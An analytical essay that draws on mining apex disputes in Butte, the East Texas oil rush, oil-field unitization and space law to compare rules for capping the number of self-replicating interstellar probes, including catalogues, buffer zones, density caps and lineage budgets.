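The rule was meant to give discoverers the full benefit of what they found. It worked reasonably well in the early mining districts, where quartz veins were easy to see and ran roughly parallel. But many veins fork, twist, cross one another or stop at a fault, and some ore does not lie in veins at all. The rule depended on every vein having one top and an unbroken body, much as "five per star system" depends on every star system having an edge.

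Butte's copper veins were especially tangled. The mining engineer F. Augustus Heinze arrived there in 1889 and later bought a claim called the Rarus. According to the Montana Historical Society, he tunnelled from it into veins that connected with three huge copper mines belonging to larger companies, and argued that the apexes were on his land. His main opponent was the Amalgamated Copper Company, which Standard Oil executives controlled. By 1902 Heinze had 37 lawyers working on nearly 100 lawsuits, and his mining profits far exceeded his legal costs.

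Two local judges, whose elections Heinze had helped pay for, sided with him. Verdigris Project's *Butte, America’s Story Episode 280* recounts that the county's District Court accepted one of his apex claims and the Montana Supreme Court eventually rejected it. His crews worked around the clock during the appeals. Even a weak lawsuit could be worth filing, because courts often stopped all work in the disputed ground until they ruled. Hovis calls this "legal blackmail", since settling was cheaper than waiting.

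On 23 October 1903 Amalgamated closed its Montana operations and locked out 15,000 workers. It offered to reopen if the governor called a special session of the legislature to let it move its cases away from Heinze's judges. *The Battle for Direct Legislation* (Jacobsen 1987) notes that Montana law had no provision for moving a case. The legislature met that December and passed the law Amalgamated wanted. The law later helped Heinze too, because Amalgamated got its own judges elected in 1904. In 1906 he sold his Butte mines to the company for $12 million. The sale ended the dispute by putting both sides of the boundary under one owner.

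Butte is a weak example of lawful overuse. Heinze depended on friendly judges, and in 1903 his miners kept taking ore after a court had ordered them to stop. Amalgamated would also have mined much of the same copper. The case is better evidence of the burden created by a boundary that must be proved separately for every deposit.

Owners and governments elsewhere found cheaper solutions. In southern Arizona, where copper ore lay in masses shaped more like clouds than veins, mine owners agreed to ignore the apex rule and use vertical boundaries. British Columbia, which had copied the American rule, switched to vertical boundaries for new claims in 1892–93, after which a surveyor could settle most disputes. The Colorado Mining Association's *Mining Law* still advises American owners to consider boundary agreements or buying the neighbouring claim instead of going to court.

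Older claims in British Columbia kept their apex rights, so its courts needed a rule for disputed ore. In 1897 miners sinking a shaft at the Iron Mask mine broke into a tunnel from the neighbouring Centre Star mine. Hovis reports that a judge gave the Iron Mask the right to all ore inside its vertical boundaries until the Centre Star proved that the vein was its own, and barred both from the disputed area in the meantime. The ore therefore had a presumed owner, but neither mine had a reason to rush to extract it. A probe that cannot tell which star holds a comet could similarly assign the comet to one star provisionally and make no copies there.

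### The rule of capture in East Texas

Oil is harder to divide than ore because it moves. Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it has flowed from beneath a neighbour's land. A well lowers the pressure around it and draws oil in from all sides, so a landowner who waits loses oil to neighbours who pump first. Rapid pumping also wastes oil, because the gas that pushes it upwards escapes first, the pressure drops, and some of the oil stays trapped.

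*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) quotes government estimates from the 1920s that competing drillers recovered 20 to 25 per cent of a field's oil, when 85 to 90 per cent was possible. The higher figure was probably too optimistic, since a trade journal in 1957 put recovery at 44 per cent even in fields run by a single operator.

Drillers discovered the East Texas oil field in autumn 1930. According to the Texas Ranger Hall of Fame and Museum's *Martial Law In East Texas* (1932), the field was about 49 miles long and two to eight miles wide, and had about 3,500 producing wells by January 1932. By early 1933 it had more than 10,000 wells and over 1,000 firms, though engineers later testified that 3,000 wells could have drained it.

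Some firms got most of their oil from under their neighbours' land. Seven firms with a combined 94 acres produced 50,000 barrels a day, or roughly 500 barrels an acre, while the field averaged 10.

So much oil reached the market that the price collapsed. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission gives a low of 6 cents a barrel, when a barrel cost about 80 cents to produce. The governor sent in troops in August 1931. On 2 September the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil in Texas, limited the field to 400,000 barrels a day and each well to 225. *The Oil Wars* reports that the price then rose almost overnight from 2 cents to 85 cents. This sudden recovery suggests that overproduction was the main cause of the collapse, although the Depression had also weakened demand.

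Because the limit was set per well, firms could increase their share of the 400,000 barrels by drilling more wells, and the industry drilled about 110 a week for the next year and a half. Small firms, which gained most from draining their neighbours, drilled one well for every 9 acres, while the 24 largest firms drilled one for every 14. To hold down the total, the commission cut the allowance to 37 barrels a day per well by December 1932. With that allowance, 10,000 wells would produce 370,000 barrels a day, close to the original limit (own calculation). Texas law allowed 40 barrels for wells that needed pumping, so firms also paid $3,500 a well to install pumps on wells that flowed without them.

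All this drilling was lawful, but most of it was useless. A congressional committee reported in 1939 that the quota rules had contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells costing $26,000 each, or about $600 million (own calculation). A 1937 industry estimate was lower, at over $200 million. Libecap and Wiggins argue that owners would have had no other good reason to drill so many wells, even if they were in a hurry to sell their oil.

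Some of the overproduction was illegal. Firms smuggled "hot oil", meaning oil produced above the quota, and output peaked at over a million barrels a day in May 1933. Full compliance with the quota would have stopped the smuggling but not the drilling of unnecessary wells.

Like an occupancy rule, the Texas quota set a total by multiplying an allowance per place by the number of places. Firms could add places, so the regulator had to keep cutting the allowance. Probes that record a double star as two places also increase the number of places, but nobody on the spot can lower their cap in response.

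At the Yates oil field in west Texas, how much firms drilled depended on how their quotas were calculated. The operators began with a quota per well, saw too much drilling, and switched to a quota based on acreage, which no firm could increase by drilling. When the state took over, it based half of each quota on the number of wells. Firms immediately drilled 51 more, at a cost of $750,000.

### Running a field as one

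Unitization removes the owners' reason to race each other to pump oil. They hand the whole field to one operator and divide the net revenue according to shares fixed in advance. An owner then gains nothing by draining a neighbour, because the same share applies wherever the oil comes up. The operator earns most by drilling few wells and maintaining the field's pressure. The equivalent for probes would be to treat neighbouring stars as one unit.

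The 44 per cent recovery figure is for fields run entirely by one operator. The same journal's estimate for partly unitized fields was 39 per cent. Leaving boundaries inside a field can also be expensive. Libecap and Wiggins (1985) report in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* that the owners of the Slaughter field in west Texas could not agree on a single operation and divided it into 28 areas. To stop oil from crossing between the areas, they drilled 427 wells along the boundaries and pumped water down them. This cost about $156 million in total, although none of the wells was needed to produce oil.

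Despite the gains, owners had fully unitized only 12 of some 3,000 American fields by 1947. They mostly disagreed about shares, because each firm knew more about its own land than about the rest, and engineers interpreted the same rock differently. At the Prentice field, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

Firms agreed much more easily before anyone had drilled, when none of them knew whether a formula would favour it. Federal rules encouraged owners to unitize before drilling, while Oklahoma and Texas allowed it only after they had developed the field. The table shows the share of each state's oil that came from completely unitized fields.

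| State | When owners could agree | Who had to agree | Share in 1948 | Share in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Before drilling | A majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63 per cent, by acreage | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

After adjusting for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that federal policy put Wyoming's share 59 percentage points above that of Texas in 1975. Three states are a small sample, and on federal land a single landlord also collected royalties and had its own reasons to want efficient production. But older federal fields, where drilling had come first, had the same disputes as fields in Texas, which supports the view that timing mattered. The evidence on recovery is weaker because the 1957 figures are a trade journal's estimates, and the fields that owners managed to unitize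 may have differed in other ways from the rest.

### Celestial bodies and safety zones

Space law has not yet settled what a deposit is. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, but the treaty does not define "celestial body". The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* reports that the term is generally taken to cover any natural object beyond the Earth's atmosphere. It also quotes a narrower definition from 1966, covering only objects that "cannot be artificially moved from their natural orbits". Under the narrower definition, an asteroid would stop being a celestial body once someone had the technology to move it out of its orbit.

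The treaty also does not mention resources. *Non-Appropriation, No Problem* (Wrench, 2019) argues that the treaty bans only claims to territory, so miners may own what they extract. Other scholars think this reading twists the text to suit commercial ambitions. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have barred ownership of resources still in the ground, but no spacefaring nation has ratified it. By contrast, a US law of 2015 lets citizens own and sell the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and Japan and the United Arab Emirates have also created such rights.

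These laws resemble the rule of capture, because ownership begins when somebody removes the material. Supporters compare this with fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. The Space Review objects that fish replace themselves and minerals do not. Even fish are hard to share when a stock crosses a border and each country sets its own catch. An asteroid would probably suffer less from a race than an oil field, because rock, unlike oil, does not flow towards whoever extracts it first.

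A mining operation on a very small asteroid may also leave no room for anyone else. The Space Review notes that this could amount to appropriating the whole asteroid, which the treaty forbids, though the same operation on the Moon would occupy only a tiny patch.

Safety zones raise the same question of size. White's *Property and sovereignty in space* describes them as areas where others must not interfere with people, equipment or operations. They are part of the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that 50 nations had signed by January 2025. The Accords set no standard radius, so the boundaries will depend on what operators claim and what others accept. A zone around a mine of fixed size might cause little trouble, but a growing factory like Freitas's would need an ever larger zone.

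### How far does the comparison with probes hold?

Courts eventually corrected some of the errors in Butte, but in Texas they were too slow. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission quotes the Railroad Commission's chairman complaining that lawsuits took six months to two years, while operators ran their wells "wide open". Probes near Earth might be easier to supervise than those wells, because a ruling could reach them long before a factory as slow as Freitas's had built its first probe. The same ruling would reach probes on the far side of the Galaxy far too late.

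Disputes on Earth also came to light because somebody was losing money. Amalgamated sued Heinze over its copper, and large oil firms pressed for limits because they lost most from falling pressure. No such dispute arises between two factories that take material from the same comet cloud, especially if they are copies with the same instructions. The designers bear the loss and may never learn of it. But copies also lack the competing interests that led small firms in Texas to block an agreement, and their designers can agree on shares before launch, as federal leaseholders did before drilling.

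The largest difference between these cases and self-replicating probes is that mines and oil wells do not reproduce. The rigs, steel and money for the East Texas wells came from elsewhere, so doubling the number of wells did not double the rate of drilling. At 110 a week, the 23,000 unnecessary wells would have taken about four years to drill (own calculation). Each new well also reduced the allowance for all the others, which made the next one less profitable. A probe that copies itself on matter outside the count adds another machine that can do the same, and neither machine earns a profit that further copying could reduce.

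## Which definitions close the gaps, and at what cost?

If a probe copies itself on matter the rule doesn't count, nothing else slows it. The rule must therefore either cover every place a probe can reach or limit copying without counting places.

### A fixed catalogue of permitted sites

Designers could settle the doubtful cases themselves and send each probe out with a list. Each entry would name a star or group of stars, give the number of probes allowed there and a working radius, and cover only bodies orbiting within that radius. On arrival, a probe would identify the star by its position, mass and colour, look up the entry and count the probes already present, so it would never have to decide whether a pair is one unit or two. If the designers had missed a companion star, the two stars would share one allowance, so the mistake would add no copies. The total number of probes would be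 the sum of the allowances, which the designers would know at launch.

The list would leave out most of the Galaxy. In *Gaia DR4 Day!* (2026), the astronomy blogger telescoper puts Gaia's census at about one billion stars, or one per cent of the Galaxy's total. *Gaia space telescope produces largest star catalogue to date* (2026), from the German space agency DLR, gives about two billion objects of all kinds. The list will also soon be out of date, because it uses only about half of the data the satellite collected (CNRS, *Gaia DR4*, 2026).

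Catalogues also miss faint objects near the Sun. *A Volume-Limited Sample of Ultracool Dwarfs. II* (2024) found 20 to 80 per cent more L dwarfs, a class that includes the warmer brown dwarfs, than many earlier estimates. The chance that an unknown brown dwarf lies nearer than Alpha Centauri would have been about 20 per cent before anyone looked, and it is lower now that infrared surveys have searched the sky (own calculation). *The Likelihood of Hosting Undetected Brown Dwarfs in the Solar Vicinity* (Bakirova and Malkov, 2025) puts the chance at about 51 per cent, which is too high because that figure is the share of nearby systems with any neighbour that close. Most of those neighbours are stars, which astronomers would have noticed long ago, and brown dwarfs make up only about a fifth of the objects in *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census*.

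An incomplete list is a smaller problem than it seems, because a probe can explore a star without copying itself there. In Barlow's later phase, stripped-down probes visit most stars, and only about 400 million sites need a factory. Gaia lists five times that many objects, although they are concentrated on the Sun's side of the Galaxy.

The catalogue's age is a bigger problem. Barlow expects the exploration to take about 10 million years. If the catalogue has a star's velocity wrong by 0.1 kilometres per second, the star's predicted position will be off by about a parsec by then (own calculation). Bakirova and Malkov calculate that the average system's nearest neighbour is only 1.28 parsecs away, so a probe could easily match an entry to the wrong star.

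Designers could reduce both problems by issuing the catalogue in stages. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests allocating property in space in a similar way, with the first 1,000 light-years allocated now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, so that people can fix faults between rounds. Barlow's probes would take about 110,000 years to cross one shell, while a radio message takes 1,000 (own calculation), so a new edition would arrive long before the probes needed it. If no edition arrived, the probes would stop at the edge of the last shell. But Barlow warns that accepting updates makes colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses, and a forged catalogue could permit any number of probes.

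### A ban on unassigned matter

A ban on copying in places that belong to no unit would stop probes from lawfully multiplying there until they ran out of material. A probe's assembler would stay off until the territory test returned the name of a unit with room for another probe, so the probe could not copy itself if the test returned nothing.

A ban on using unassigned matter doesn't stop a probe from mining an asteroid in a full system and assembling the parts beyond the boundary, because the asteroid belongs to a unit. To close this gap, the rule must allow a copy only if the source of the material and the place of assembly are in the same unit and that unit has room.

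The ban leaves a lot of material unused. Rogue planets alone may amount to 80 Earth masses per star, about 200,000 times the mass of the Sun's asteroid belt (own calculation). Colonies like Barlow's would hardly need it. The ban would have a greater effect on a damaged probe that could get no further than a rogue planet, because it could not build its own replacement there. Designers could allow a replacement if the old probe shuts down permanently, but they would need a reliable way to confirm the shutdown.

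The ban also doesn't settle whether a double star is one unit, or which star a comet belongs to when it lies in the regions of two stars. It works only when combined with a definition that settles both questions.

### Treating a place as full if any reading says so

Designers who can't choose between definitions could use several at once. Before launch they list the readings of "star system" that they consider reasonable. A probe then counts the probes in its unit under each reading, itself included, giving the numbers *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on, and copies itself only if

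the largest of *N*₁, *N*₂, … < *c*

where *c* is the cap. A reading that places the probe in no unit counts as full. Because every copy has to satisfy every reading, the total can't exceed the cap times the number of units under any of them:

total ≤ *c* × (the smallest number of units under any reading)

A loose reading does not raise the limit as long as a strict one is also on the list. In the model region with a cap of ten, the limit is therefore 1,000 probes, as the designers intended, instead of 1,400 or 29,400.

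Some readings are too strict. Counting "everything bound together by gravity" as one system, for example, would limit the whole Galaxy to ten probes. The designers therefore have to write out the list of readings, since a probe left to decide which ones are reasonable might add that one or drop a useful one.

This method also works when star systems change over time, if the list includes past states. When a passing star separates a wide pair, the star without probes gets a new allowance under the reading "bound now", but not under "bound at any time since the first probe arrived". When Gliese 710 passes through the Oort cloud, some of the Sun's probes count toward Gliese 710 under the nearest-star reading, but all of them still count toward the Sun under the energy test.

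Two probes could still break the cap by acting at once. If a place holds nine probes and two of them each see room for one more, both start a copy and the place ends up with 11. To prevent this, a probe could announce by radio that it plans to copy itself and wait for objections. Across a pair of stars 10,000 au apart, a message and its reply take about 116 days (own calculation), which is trivial compared with the centuries a factory needs.

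Counting also requires recognising other probes. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) modelled mutated probes that consume the originals, and found that the mutants would replace them and spread through the Galaxy. Chen, Ni and Ong advise against programming probes to stop copying once they have mutated too far to recognise the originals as their own kind. That advice suits designers who want exploration to continue, but it is dangerous for an occupancy rule, because a probe that doesn't recognise other probes will count a full system as empty. A cautious count should include any working machine.

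This remedy requires the most measurement. The probe needs masses and velocities for the energy test, distances to every nearby star, a record of past companions and a census of other probes. If any of these is missing, it must treat the site as full, so a probe with poor instruments leaves sites unused rather than making extra copies.

### Joint units and buffer zones

Designers could merge two stars' overlapping regions into one unit with one allowance, much as unitization merges the claims on an oil field. A comet in the overlap then has only one possible owner, and neither star's probes gain by reaching it first.

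Merging can spread from star to star. If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, all three become one unit, even if A and C are far apart. Mathematicians study such chains in percolation theory. For equal spheres scattered at random, an endless chain forms once points lie inside an average of about 0.34 spheres, and mixed sizes raise that threshold slightly. For the tidal spheres of stars near the Sun, the average is 0.46 with the higher estimate of stellar density and 0.29 with the lower one. On the higher estimate, the Sun would belong to a unit that extended endlessly through space as crowded as its neighbourhood. On the lower one, or with the more accurate ellipsoids, the groups stay finite (own calculation). A rule should not depend so heavily on how many faint stars astronomers have counted. Barlow's map, which joins stars less than 100 light-years apart, would be an even worse basis for units,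 because Barlow expects its chain to span most of the Galaxy.

Smaller regions avoid the endless chain. If every system's region had a radius of 100,000 au, about a quarter of systems would overlap a neighbour, but the groups of overlapping systems would remain small (own calculation). These groups would change as stars moved. Gliese 710's region would overlap the Sun's for roughly 125,000 years (own calculation), and if the Sun's system already had its maximum number of probes, no probe could copy itself at either star during that time.

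A buffer zone removes the overlap between systems by leaving that space unused. Suppose probes may copy themselves only within 30,000 au of a star. Two such regions overlap only if the stars are less than 60,000 au apart, which is true of fewer than one per cent of neighbouring systems. All the planets and asteroids remain available, along with about 83 per cent of the comets in Correa-Otto and Calandra's model cloud (own calculation). The unused comets are a small loss for a boundary that probes can check by measuring distance.

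The buffer has to be wide enough to cover both the error in the probe's measurements and the distance the boundary moves while a copy is being built. The midpoint between the Sun and Alpha Centauri moves at about 16 kilometres per second relative to the Sun, or 3,400 au in the 1,000 years that Freitas's factory needs (own calculation). This is far less than the "huge buffer zones" that one of harsimony's commenters thought property claims would need, because even a slow factory finishes long before the stars have moved far.

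A buffer doesn't help with wide binaries, whose stars may be well within 30,000 au of each other. It also creates more unassigned space, which would make the problem worse unless copying there were banned.

### Five probes per cubic parsec

The density cap, which has no known author, limits the number of probes per volume of space, so it needs no definition of a star system. The cap is very loose near the Sun, where it allows about 62 probes per system, or 47 for each of the roughly 3,600 individual stars and brown dwarfs in the 20-parsec census (own calculation).

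The same cap is extremely strict in a dense cluster. *Habitability in the Omega Centauri Cluster* (Kane and Deveny, 2018) gives the cluster's core a density of 3,000 solar masses per cubic parsec and an average stellar mass of 0.4 solar masses. That makes 7,500 stars per cubic parsec, or one probe for every 1,500 stars. *The radial distribution of blue straggler stars* gives the cluster M3 a density of 6,000 stars per cubic parsec, or one probe for every 1,200 stars (own calculation). The cap therefore allows about 70,000 times as many probes per star near the Sun as in Omega Centauri. Designers who wanted a few probes at each star would get far too many near the Sun and almost none in the cluster.

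The cap limits the total, at least in theory. If the Galaxy is a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, as Barlow assumes, a limit of five probes per cubic parsec allows about 1.1 trillion probes (own calculation), or nearly three for each of Barlow's 400 billion stars.

The designers must also fix the origin, axes and motion of the probes' shared grid before launch. No choice of motion suits every star. If the grid stays still relative to the Galactic centre, the Sun crosses a one-parsec cell every 4,100 years. If the grid rotates around the centre at the Sun's rate, stars near the Sun cross cells much more slowly, but stars 1,000 parsecs closer to the centre move through the grid at about 30 kilometres per second (own calculation). Two groups of designers might choose different grids. If each group's probes counted only their own kind, every region would hold twice the intended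 number.

The motion can also remove the limit on the total number of probes. Suppose five probes are scattered through a star's comet cloud as the star drifts towards an empty cell at 20 kilometres per second. The first probe to cross is alone in the new cell, so the rule allows four more. If it is about 10,500 au ahead of the others, a factory like Freitas's has time to build all four before the others arrive. The star now has nine probes, and the same thing can happen at the next empty cell. With a crossing every 49,000 years, one star could gain about 800 probes in 10 million years (own calculation). To prevent this, the cells would have to move with the stars, and the designers would again need to decide where one star's territory ends.

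### A budget carried by the lineage

Designers can limit the total number of probes without defining any territory. Each probe carries a whole number, its *budget*, which counts the probe itself and all the descendants it may still have. The first probe starts with a budget of *B*. When a probe with budget *b* builds a copy, it gives the copy *s* and keeps *b* − *s*, and both must be at least 1. A probe with a budget of 1 therefore can't copy itself.

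Copying leaves the sum of the two budgets unchanged:

(*b* − *s*) + *s* = *b*

The budgets of all the probes therefore always add up to *B*. Since each probe holds at least 1,

number of probes ≤ sum of their budgets = *B*

A destroyed probe's budget is never reissued, so *B* limits the number of probes ever built, including the first, and the number of copies can't exceed *B* − 1. This limit stays the same whether a probe counts Alpha Centauri as one place or 25, and even if it settles on a rogue planet.

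The proof assumes that the parent gives up the budget the copy receives, that every copy inherits the same rule, and that no probe can obtain a budget from anywhere else. The first assumption is safer if the parent deducts the copy's share before handing it over, because a power failure between the two steps then destroys part of the budget instead of duplicating it.

Occasional failures to deduct would barely raise the number of probes. Suppose this happens once in a million copyings, the fault doesn't pass to the copies, and each probe gives away half its budget each time. A budget of 400 billion takes about 39 rounds to divide into single probes, and the expected excess is about 0.002 per cent (own calculation). But if a probe passes the fault to all its descendants, their number has no limit.

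*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* argues that errors build up in any self-replicating system whose parts have finite accuracy, while Ellery replies that protecting the stored instructions prevents this. Either way, most damage would only stop a probe from copying itself. The budget fails only if damage disables the step that deducts from it and leaves the rest of the machinery working, so designers should make the assembler physically unable to start without a deduction.

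Ellery's shrinking memory tail partly shows how to do this, but the parent and the copy both continue with the shortened tail, so each copying duplicates the remaining allowance instead of dividing it. For exploring the Galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 generations with two offspring each and gives a total of 424 billion probes, though Ellery's own formula yields 282 billion. One extra memory cell would triple that figure. Adding one to a divided budget would allow only one more probe (own calculation), but damage to a leading digit could add billions, so the number needs error correction too.

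A physical budget would be harder to forge. Freitas and Merkle describe a "vitamin architecture", in which a machine can't make certain parts and has to get them from outside. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve*, treat control over scarce metals at the lunar south pole as a kill switch for machines on the Moon. An interstellar lineage would have to carry its whole supply from the start. If each copy needed a kilogram of chips, 1,000 probes would need a tonne, which is easy to carry, but 400 billion would need 400 million tonnes, about 37 times the mass of Freitas's fuelled vehicle (own calculation). A budget of parts therefore suits a small mission, but a mission to the whole Galaxy has to store its budget as a number in memory.

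The budget also needs a definition of a copy. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a study of self-reproducing patterns on a grid, concludes that a record of what a machine actually did isn't enough to define self-reproduction, because building and copying differ only in what would have happened under other conditions. Designers could avoid this problem by counting every assembler against the budget, whatever its design. Barlow's stripped-down probes would then not count, and a probe couldn't get around the limit by building something slightly different from itself.

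When the budget is divided among probes, any probe that fails in flight takes its share with it. Barlow limits each hop to a distance that probes have at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If one copy in ten is lost along with half of its parent's budget, only about 14 per cent of the original budget remains after 39 rounds (own calculation). A parent could send most of the copy's share by radio after the copy arrived, but the design would then have to guarantee that each message worked only once.

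A budget also doesn't spread probes out. A lineage with 1,000 permits could use them all at one star, which would satisfy designers who wanted to limit the total but not those who wanted to protect local asteroids or see many systems. Adding an occupancy rule would help. Errors in drawing system boundaries would matter less than they would without a budget, because they could put probes in the wrong place but could not raise the total above *B*.

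### Six difficult cases

In the table, the cap is five and star A already has five probes. A sixth probe arrives in one of six places:

- beside A's close companion
- beside a companion 10,000 au away
- on a comet in the overlap between A's region and that of an empty, unrelated star
- on an empty rogue planet far from A
- on an interstellar object passing A
- on one of A's comets while an empty star passes closer to it than A

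Each entry shows whether the probe may copy itself under that remedy. "Unsettled" means that the answer depends on a further definition. The buffer row assumes a ban on copying more than 30,000 au from a star (own analysis).

| Remedy | Close binary | Wide binary | Comet in an overlap | Rogue planet | Visiting object | Passing star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catalogue | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Only if it orbits the empty star | No, unless listed | No | No |
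| Ban on unassigned matter | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | No | No, if units include only bound bodies | Unsettled |
| Full if any reading says so | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Joint units | No | No | No | Unsettled | Unsettled | No, while the regions overlap |
| Buffer zones | Unsettled | Unsettled | No | No | No in the buffer, unsettled closer in | No in the buffer, unsettled closer in |
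| Five per cubic parsec | No | Usually no | Depends on the cell | Yes, if its cell has room | Depends on the cell | Depends on the cell |
| Lineage budget | Yes, if its budget exceeds 1 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

"Usually no" for the density cap means that a cell wall would separate about 7 per cent of pairs 10,000 au apart (own calculation). Only the cautious count and the lineage budget give a complete answer in every column. The cautious count leaves all six places unused, while the lineage budget allows a copy at any of them and deducts each copy from the total.

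### Precise rules or the probe's own judgement?

A probe that follows a precise rule will sometimes apply it to cases the rule's designers did not foresee. The alternative is a broad standard, such as "do not crowd a star system", that leaves the details to the probe. One suggestion of this kind, from general writing on self-replicating spacecraft, is to give probes a clear understanding of the dangers of uncontrolled copying.

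Forethought warns that a code could be too minimal to stop rogue actors, or so expansive and hard to change that it blocks moral and social progress. The second danger is smaller for a copying rule, because a rule that is too strict leaves asteroids unused and stars without factories, but stripped-down probes can still explore them.

Applying a standard also requires judgement, which probes of limited intelligence, as Barlow suggests, might lack. Even good judgement would sometimes be wrong. If 400 billion probes each made one decision and one decision in a billion were wrong, there would be 400 mistakes (own calculation). A probe that misjudged because of a design flaw would also pass that flaw to its copies.

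Designers could still let a probe use its judgement, but only to refuse copies that a precise rule, such as a lineage budget, allowed. The probe could then hold back if it found an unlisted civilisation or a kind of double star that its designers had not imagined. Selection would favour lineages that seldom refused, but even one that never refused could build no more probes than its budget allowed.
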